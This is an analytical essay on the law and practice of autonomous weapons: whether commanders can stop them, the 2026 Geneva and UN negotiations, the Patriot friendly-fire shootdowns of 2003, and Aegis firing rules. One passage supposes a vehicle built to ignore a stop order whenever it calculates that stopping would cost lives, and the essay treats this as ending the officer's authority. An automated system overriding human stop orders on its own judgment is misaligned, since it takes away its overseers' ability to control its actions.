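The phrase "becomes apparent" creates a similar loophole, because nothing becomes apparent if nobody watches the vehicle. The duties of constant care and verification should rule out deliberately not watching, but neither specifies how often a commander must check on a vehicle that is working through a list of targets.

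A different part of Article 57 may more effectively restrict weapons that cannot be called off. Attackers must choose the means of attack that will cause the least civilian harm without giving up military advantage, and Schmitt and Thurnher call this duty the key to the whole controversy. They conclude that the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would harm fewer civilians, would be as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. Suppose the brigade has two vehicles, one with a radio link and one without, and civilians use the road past the depot. Sending the one without a link would be hard to justify. If the enemy is jamming every frequency, neither vehicle can receive an order to stop, and the commander has to compare them with other options, such as sending a demolition team or waiting until night.

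The same duty supports one of their arguments against a ban. If an autonomous weapon had better sensors than the available crewed weapons, a ban would oblige the attacker to use a weapon that harms more civilians. That is possible, but they wrote in 2013, when in their view no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage, so they were comparing existing weapons with hypothetical ones.

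The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets this body of law, does not claim that every unstoppable weapon is illegal either. According to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate told the September talks that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. The delegate said users must instead control the weapon's effects, meaning they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. This is close to the planning defence. The ICRC differs from Schmitt and Thurnher mainly in wanting specific limits rather than a general test of what a reasonable attacker would do.

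The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two of those limits. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a sensor may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, but a weapon given its description during that time may find it later.

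Some states also wanted people to keep control of the weapon during the operation. One phrase proposed in September would have humans "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Air defence is the strongest example for Singapore's side, but destroying parked trucks doesn't require split-second reactions, and a rule could require the ability to stop an attack where there is time to use it. Existing law does not state such a rule, so its supporters have to derive it case by case from the duties to take care and to choose the least harmful means.

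### What the law lets an army destroy

A designation records a commander's decision about an object and does not change the object's legal status. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The staff therefore have to test each item on a target list, and the result can go out of date. An army truck contributes by its nature, while a bakery van that the enemy has requisitioned contributes by its use. When that use ends, the van normally becomes a civilian object again, even if it is still on the list.

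The army has already captured the depot, which raises a further problem. The protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary, and it is doubtful whether blowing up a truck the army already holds counts. If it does not, the detailed rules on attacks may not apply, though the duty of constant care still does, since it covers all military operations. The relevant rule would then be Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbids the army to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes a breach a war crime.

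Under these rules, the lawfulness of destroying an item depends partly on what it is and who owns it:

- An enemy army truck becomes the property of the capturing state as booty of war. The army may generally destroy it, as it may destroy its own trucks.
- A private haulier's lorry that happened to be inside the fence does not become booty. The army needs an imperative reason to burn it, for example that the enemy will retake the site by evening and use the lorry to supply its guns.
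- A crate of surgical dressings has to survive. The First Geneva Convention forbids an army to destroy captured medical stores intentionally.

The staff may have put all of these on one list under the word "materiel". The vehicle would treat them alike.

Necessity can also end during the mission. The brigade commander wanted the depot destroyed because the army could not hold it for long. If reinforcements arrive at noon and the army decides to stay, her reason no longer applies, and neither does the legal basis for burning the haulier's lorry. A stop order from a commander with authority over the mission is good evidence, though not proof, that the necessity has ended. It is hard to argue that war imperatively demands destruction the commander no longer wants, but she may have given the order only to save ammunition.

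### Orders to attack and orders to stop

Even if all 23 remaining items are lawful targets, the mandate gives nobody a right to continue. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military objectives but does not entitle a soldier to carry them out against orders. His permission to fire comes from his commanders, who can withdraw it. The vehicle has no right of its own to continue. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the Geneva expert group's draft of December 2025, states that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and nothing in the draft suggests that machines have rights.

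A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order to attack, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under Article 33 of the International Criminal Court's statute, obeying an order can excuse a soldier from a war crime only if he had a legal obligation to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A human crew ordered to burn the surgical dressings would have to consider whether the order was lawful. The vehicle cannot make that judgement, so the people who load its target list must make it.

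An order to stop rarely raises this problem, because the law contains no general duty to attack. A soldier who thinks the order is foolish can obey it and complain afterwards without risking a war crime. He has to be sure that the person giving it is entitled to do so, unless the danger is immediate, in which case anyone can give it. He does not have to examine whether stopping is lawful, although he would have to examine whether an order to fire was.

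An order to stop is harder to judge when it exposes friendly troops. Suppose item 18 is a loaded rocket launcher, enemy soldiers have crept back to it, and a friendly platoon is crossing the yard. The officer cannot see the platoon and orders the vehicle to stop. If the vehicle obeys, soldiers on his own side may die. His order may be negligent, and he may face punishment under his country's military law. But it would be hard to call the order a breach of the rules on attack, which protect civilians and people who are out of the fight, and do not oblige an army to keep its own fighting troops safe. The platoon could normally shoot back in self-defence.

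The position changes somewhat if the people in the yard are villagers. Under Article 58 of the protocol, an army must take precautions, as far as feasible, to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. The officer would then also have to weigh a legal duty in favor of firing, although he might meet it by moving the villagers instead.

The officer may know that the people at the launcher are his own engineers, which a heat sensor would not show. If the vehicle were designed to ignore a stop order whenever it calculated that stopping would lead to deaths, he could stop it only when its calculation did not predict deaths from stopping. Article 57 also allows attackers to suspend an attack, which is less drastic than cancelling it. The vehicle could hold its fire and keep tracking the launcher while the officer checks by radio. He would lose perhaps half a minute,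 and in this example that could be enough time for the launcher to fire. Any arrangement that removed this risk would also remove his authority.

### Who answers for what happens after the order

Suppose the vehicle destroys eight more items after the order to stop. If the operator received a valid order and kept the vehicle firing, he can be court-martialled for disobedience, even if all eight were lawful targets. Disobedience is not in itself a war crime. To convict him of one, prosecutors would have to prove an unlawful attack or unlawful destruction, generally committed with intent and knowledge. If he pressed the stop button and nothing happened, he is probably not the one to blame.

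The commander may be responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or punish them. The doctrine assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. The vehicle cannot commit one, so if no human subordinate is guilty either, prosecutors must examine what the commander did herself. For example, she may have sent the vehicle out although its receiver had failed every test, or left it running for an hour after learning that it had not carried out the order, when engineers could have disabled it.

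Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the people who launch and program autonomous weapons remain fully responsible for proportionality. But the International Criminal Court might not convict a commander who carelessly trusted a bad radio, because she did not intend to destroy anything unlawfully. Her own country's courts may have lesser offences that fit better, such as neglect of duty.

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which repeats a rule from 1907, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The 2025 draft from Geneva also calls on states to investigate incidents that may involve violations, and rules out transferring responsibility to machines.

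Other countries, however, have no claim merely because a vehicle ignored an order from its own side. If all eight items were enemy army trucks, this is a serious but internal disciplinary matter for the army. If one was the haulier's lorry and no military necessity remained, the state may owe him compensation through his government, even if the only cause was a broken antenna.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

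The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the talks to the early hours of September 5. On the evening of September 4, the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for running past midnight while keeping the official date.

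The group's December 2025 draft contained concrete limits on what people may delegate to a weapon. Delegates later changed many passages, so it is not the adopted text. The draft asked states to restrict the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It also asked them to limit weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Under these limits, the vehicle at the depot could not have turned a list of 40 trucks into a search for trucks in general.

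The draft asked states to make sure that people could deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapon had a mechanism to destroy, switch off or neutralise itself. The "and/or" meant that a state could comply by fitting a timer. A vehicle that shuts itself down at dusk would meet the requirement even if nobody could deactivate it at noon, so the clause would not have guaranteed the officer a working stop order. The draft did not define "timely", and it introduced all these measures with "should".

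By the final week, the chair's text no longer mentioned the number of engagements. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were among those who asked for the reference to be restored. A cap on engagements matters at the depot, where the vehicle could destroy 40 objects or 400 within the same fence and the same hours. The ICRC noted that the text also set no maximum area or duration. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional, while Canada said the measures were neither existing obligations nor a list that states had to apply in full.

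A week after the adoption, in den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records in another machine transcript. He described prohibitions, rules on accountability, and a requirement for control and human judgment, along with measures to implement that requirement. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's gives the final wording on deactivation, so the December clause shows what states were negotiating, but not necessarily what they accepted.

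The chair explained that the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, classifies weapons partly by what the department intends. A depot vehicle with an autonomous mode that the army never means to use could therefore avoid senior review under the directive and still count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva description. The two are much closer in how they treat target groups. The chair's example of a "specific group of targets" was a particular formation that personnel had identified themselves. If personnel give the weapon a class of targets and it decides which objects belong, it falls within the description. The December draft added that a weapon used only to destroy objects was not excluded, so the word "lethal" does not exclude the depot vehicle.

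Delegates also argued over word order. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control", and the chair changed this to "control and human judgment" in the last week. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase, read as one concept, suggested that a human must keep controlling the system while it operates. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one. Turkey stated for the record that neither term requires constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

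Other changes went further. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also objects that the text now covers only international humanitarian law. The chair's phrase was "international law applicable in armed conflict", which Britain considered broad enough to include every relevant obligation. The narrower wording may therefore lose less than the campaigners fear.

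Losing the predictability requirement is more serious. A commander who cannot recall a weapon can comply with Article 57 only by foreseeing what it will do. The ICRC had asked states to keep the requirement because it put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. States that defend autonomous weapons by pointing to careful planning also have good reason to want it.

### A vote in New York and two more years in Geneva

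In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In December 2024 the full General Assembly had passed a milder resolution, which set up a meeting on the subject, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The 2026 vote shows that the United States and Israel were willing to oppose negotiations openly, but it does not prove that they had changed their minds, because the two resolutions had different aims.

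The resolution did not oblige anyone to negotiate, and the Geneva convention works by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. The convention's Review Conference, held every five years, met from November 16 to 20. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. During the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, up from 76 in September.

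Early on Saturday, November 21, the conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that the group will develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, said that they settled on "develop" instead.

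Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that they could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how. The United States likewise prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

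Washington also has a more technical objection, to the term "human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* summarises an earlier session in which American delegates argued that the term was new, that existing law did not require it, and that states understood it in different ways. They wanted the group to spell out the existing legal duties and practical measures for meeting them. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the Pentagon's own standard of "appropriate" human judgment is no more precise. Turkey does not want the group's work to lead to a binding treaty, and it asked for assurance that the report would not affect legitimate research or require anyone to share source code.

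Supporters of a treaty answer that national guidelines are part of the problem. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law, and said that another round of discussion would not settle what ten years of talks had left open. The disputes over Article 57 support the warning about national approaches. Governments that all accept the existing law disagree about whether it requires any continuing human control over a weapon, so an officer's ability to stop an attack may depend on which country built the vehicle. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a one-year deadline because armies were already testing and deploying these weapons.

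China and Britain took positions in between. Both welcomed the September report and wanted the work to continue under the convention by consensus, but neither called for a treaty at the preparatory meeting.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC, in a statement quoted by A News, regretted that states had missed "an opportunity". The new mandate is at least for an instrument rather than only elements of one, but the countries that prevented negotiations in 2026 can also prevent a binding result in 2028.

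Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as another possible place to negotiate. States could adopt a treaty there by vote, without consensus. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel, which all invest heavily in autonomous weapons, voted against negotiations in October.

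## The Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

In the Geneva talks, Singapore cited air defence as a task too fast for constant human control. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has had an automatic mode for fast attacks since it entered service in 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Between those two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. In the F/A-18 case, an officer apparently ordered launchers to get ready and unintentionally caused them to fire.

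### How a battery classified a track and when it fired

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the software uses its flight profile and other characteristics to classify it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. One of these characteristics is the object's reply to an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). Friendly aircraft reply automatically through a transponder, so a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder looks more like an enemy.

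*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for launching a missile after Patriot has classified a target. John Hawley was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence systems. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement.

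The crew could also block a launch by keeping the launchers on standby, and could try to abort a missile in flight. But British investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had only about one minute to decide whether to fire. There was even less time to abort a missile after launch. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the F/A-18 pilot's father said that the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch.

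Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes about identity are much more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" because it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. He also objects that the automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement in progress.

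The Army first told Patriot crews not to use the system's automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles too quickly for people to manage each step. Hawley says the Army came out of the war complacent and too trusting of the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge got no answer. The crew fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes these events in its summary of the RAF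 board of inquiry.

An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, and the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries, but the rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence without permission from above. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, confirms that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, only a self-defence role against anti-radiation missiles. The misclassification therefore let the crew fire on its own authority at an aircraft that the battery had no mission to attack.

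The classification criteria were written to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery's encrypted challenge worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would probably not have answered either challenge.

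The battery also had a poor link to battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew used a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a wider picture of the airspace.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says the Tornado reportedly missed a zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The later British inquiry found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures, but criticised those procedures for not taking into account where the Patriot batteries were.

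If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In the British account the crew launched the missile, so a person apparently made the final decision, but that person had little information beyond the software's classification. US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, found no negligence, and disciplined nobody.

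### The F-16

On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Central Command announced the next day (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*). The Defense Science Board says he mistook the battery for an enemy one. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that he was looking for Iraqi air defences then, so he presumably already had permission to attack them.

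StrategyPage and Government Executive both report that the Patriot crew had taken cover, from Iraqi mortar fire according to StrategyPage, and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to halt an engagement. Government Executive also reports that the radar mistook the F-16 for an enemy. A battery on automatic with its launchers ready would normally fire at a target that met its criteria, so it is unclear why this one did not. The launchers may have been on standby, or Government Executive may be wrong that the radar misidentified the aircraft. A radar lock alone does not prove that a launch was coming.

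The pilot knew for certain that the aircraft was friendly, but without a direct link to the battery could not tell the Patriot crew to stop in time. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Lambeth on other aircrews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. They took evasive action and made "frantic calls" to airborne radar planes to get the battery to break its lock. Government Executive describes an Army briefing on the lessons of the war that called for better ways for air defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

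### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

Two Patriot missiles destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala on April 2 as he flew back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, also reported a missile and judged that it was aimed at the battery and the troops it was protecting. The two reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

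Hawley says that there was no ballistic missile, only a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. In his account, the interceptor turned on its own seeker near the expected target, searched for a missile and detected White's jet. Central Command says that the crews mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile. The Defense Science Board also says that the system classified a coalition aircraft as a ballistic missile, but does not explain how in its public summary. If Hawley is right, the crews never selected the jet, and the second report may have been weaker confirmation than it seemed, since interference could have produced false tracks on both radars.

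According to Hawley, after the Tornado's loss commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before firing. When the supposed missile appeared, the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

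The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched, which appears to contradict Hawley's account. But in the passage of Central Command's summary quoted by NBC News, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". The summary then mentions the launch separately and says that soldiers had violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. This fits Hawley's account well, although the summary does not mention automatic mode or the standby restriction. Those two points come from Hawley, who later assessed the incidents for the Army, and his explanation is more plausible than a plain order to fire.

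The order and the setting came to mean different things because commanders had used the launchers' status as a safety catch. The effect of returning a launcher to ready depended on the engagement mode:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch at a target that meets the criteria, unless an operator halts it |

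The director's order would have meant what he thought it meant in semi-automatic mode, but the system was in automatic mode, and only its standby status kept it from firing. He intended to decide whether to fire after the launchers were ready, but by then he could only halt the engagement or abort the missiles in flight. Repeating the order word for word, as naval gunners do, would not have exposed the mistake, because the words were clear.

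A crew could have kept the second look by switching to semi-automatic before bringing the launchers to ready. That would have taken time, and Hawley says the mode gives too little support for ballistic missile engagements. A separate hold on automatic firing, which an officer could release only by ordering an engagement, would have suited the commanders' purpose better than relying on the launchers' status.

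An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not given a timely hold fire, the American air defence order to end an engagement, after launch. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and attributes the board's reasoning to hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The tactical director had only a few seconds to act after launch, which supports Hawley's view. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation may never have taken effect.

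The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, then barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was stricter than weapons hold, which still allows self-defence. Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. As of 2017, the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot.

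### Supervising a system that is usually right

During the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, Patriot crews engaged nine real ballistic missiles and shot down two coalition aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The system would still look extremely reliable to an operator at a screen, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, or about 20,000 for each aircraft shot down. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives a worse figure of three incidents in 12 engagements, but it counts the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.

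The board reached the same conclusion from the numbers of aircraft and batteries. Sixty Patriot units watching so many flights could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. The board found that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", a weakness already seen in exercises, and that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". It also criticised the Army for using largely automatic procedures and training operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but not a sky with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

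The Army's lessons briefing suggests that crews had also lost some of the skills needed to question a classification. It says that tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that their ability to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or threats specific to Iraq.

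Hawley had warned the Army about most of this in a working paper in 1992. By his account, the Army then reduced crews' experience and training. After the war, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that they mostly cannot. People watch poorly when nothing happens for hours, and a long run of correct results makes them less likely to check. When something goes wrong, they need time to work out what the system is doing before they can intervene. Routine drills do not prepare them for the unusual cases in which they are most needed.

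He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A "warm body" could satisfy a policy that only requires a human at the controls. The Pentagon's category of operator-supervised weapons assumes that the operator can intervene in time. The crew that shot down the Tornado was at the controls and had about a minute to think, but had little reason to doubt what was on the screen.

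The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that training should improve but doubts that this would solve the whole problem, because he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, another approval step would help only if the approver had information the software lacked, for example through a link to the air operations centre, and was not just a second officer looking at the same false track.

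Ding puts more of the blame on the way the Army bought the software. Raytheon developed Patriot upgrades in a fixed sequence that postponed most user testing until the design was nearly complete. By then it was too late to change much, so crews had to work around problems such as poor identification. Hawley makes the same criticism. This process helps explain why known faults remained in 2003, but it doesn't excuse the missing IFF codes or the short training.

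### The case for automatic fire

Defense against ballistic missiles is the strongest argument for the automatic mode. Despite his criticism, Hawley says that engaging them is too complex and too fast for people to control each step, and that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried. Operators can also trust the software too little and restrict it too tightly.

The results in 2003 support him up to a point. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements against Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or casualties. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed all nine as successes. A missed missile can kill far more people than the two Patriot shootdowns did. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a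 timing error in Patriot's software prevented an interception.

Bases with few defenders still face large missile attacks. During Iran's 2025 attack on Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, two Patriot batteries with roughly 44 soldiers had to defend the whole base, according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched*. Whatever mode they used, a group that small would struggle to examine each incoming missile separately.

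But nine missiles in 30 days were not a saturation attack, and the case for speed depends on correct classification. Letting software fire at ballistic missiles without waiting makes sense only if few aircraft or false tracks are misclassified as ballistic missiles. The case is even weaker for anti-radiation missiles if the crew has a minute to decide and the criteria also fit a jet coming in to land. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He said that if crews could not tell a missile from an aircraft, they needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

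### Changes after the war

The Army's lessons briefing recommended running Patriot manually and making "every effort" to avoid batteries operating autonomously. By December 2004 the Army had improved the classification software, revised its tactics and fitted battalion command posts with satellite radio links to the higher headquarters that identify targets and authorise engagements. In Britain, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for any IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. These measures directly addressed several causes of the Tornado's loss. The Army's announcement of its changes does not say whether the way standby, ready and automatic modes worked together had changed.

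Other air defences still make such mistakes. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six aircrew survived. The announcement attributes the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a system, so it is not evidence about Patriot.

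Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. Training now covers how to question a classification and includes incidents like those of 2003. But when he wrote in 2017, the Army had not made the training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

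## The Aegis ships: written firing rules and the order to hold fire

Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. It lets a captain delegate more selectively than Patriot crews could in 2003. The captain can let a written rule trigger launches against one kind of target and leave every other decision to the crew. Captains of Aegis ships have still decided to fire at the wrong aircraft. USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter and fired at a second.

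### Doctrine statements

A doctrine statement is a rule that a crew enters into Aegis before a fight. It lists conditions, such as a track's speed, altitude, direction and identity, and the action Aegis takes if a track meets all of them. The action may be an alert to an operator, a recommendation to engage, or a launch. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, describes these rules in his book *Army of None* (2018). Officers prepare sets of statements for the threats they expect, and the captain activates the ones that suit the situation.

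The Navy keeps its real statements secret, but an invented one might read: "If a track is within 15 nautical miles, below 300 feet, faster than 450 knots, on course to pass within a mile of this ship, and not identified as friendly, launch two missiles." Suppose the radar picks up an enemy anti-ship missile and, at the same distance, an American fighter with a broken transponder returning to a nearby carrier.

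| Condition | Enemy missile | American fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 nautical miles | Yes (9) | Yes (9) |
| Below 300 feet | Yes (50) | No (1,200) |
| Faster than 450 knots | Yes (560) | No (250) |
| Will pass within a mile | Yes | Yes |
| Not identified as friendly | Yes (unknown) | Yes (unknown) |
| Result | Launch | No launch |

The fighter is safe only because it is too high and too slow to meet the firing rule. If an officer removed the altitude condition to cover missiles that dive from high altitude, only the speed condition would protect the pilot. The Patriot criteria were too broad in much the same way, because they fitted a landing Tornado.

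The identity condition matters as much as the numbers. "Not identified as friendly" corresponds to weapons free, the air defence setting that permits fire at unknown aircraft. If the officer wrote "identified as hostile" instead, neither track would trigger a launch until a person or another rule had labelled it hostile. That would protect the fighter better, but the labelling would take up some of the roughly 58 seconds before the missile reached the ship.

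The statement covers a class of targets, as a mandate to destroy every truck of one type at the depot does, so it applies to the thirtieth missile as well as the first. A ship that fires under it is using an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, though the directive exempts supervised defence of this kind from senior review.

### From manual fire to Auto-Special

Scharre describes four ways to run an engagement:

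- In manual mode, a person directs each engagement.
- In Semi-Auto, the system prepares a firing solution and an operator decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the system handles more of the steps, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Despite the name, it does not fire by itself.
- In Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets the statement unless somebody intervenes.

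A captain can use several of these at once. He might put low, fast missiles under Auto-Special and leave everything that could be an aircraft under manual control. Safety then depends on how well the conditions separate missiles from aircraft.

The captain also delegates to people. The tactical action officer directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. *Battle Orders*, a US Navy training slide, asks captains how much latitude they plan to give that officer when they grant weapons release authority, and tells them to include their "philosophy for fighting the ship" in their written orders. Like commander's intent, that philosophy can guide the officer when a friendly fighter without a radio approaches low and fast, but it has no effect on a doctrine statement.

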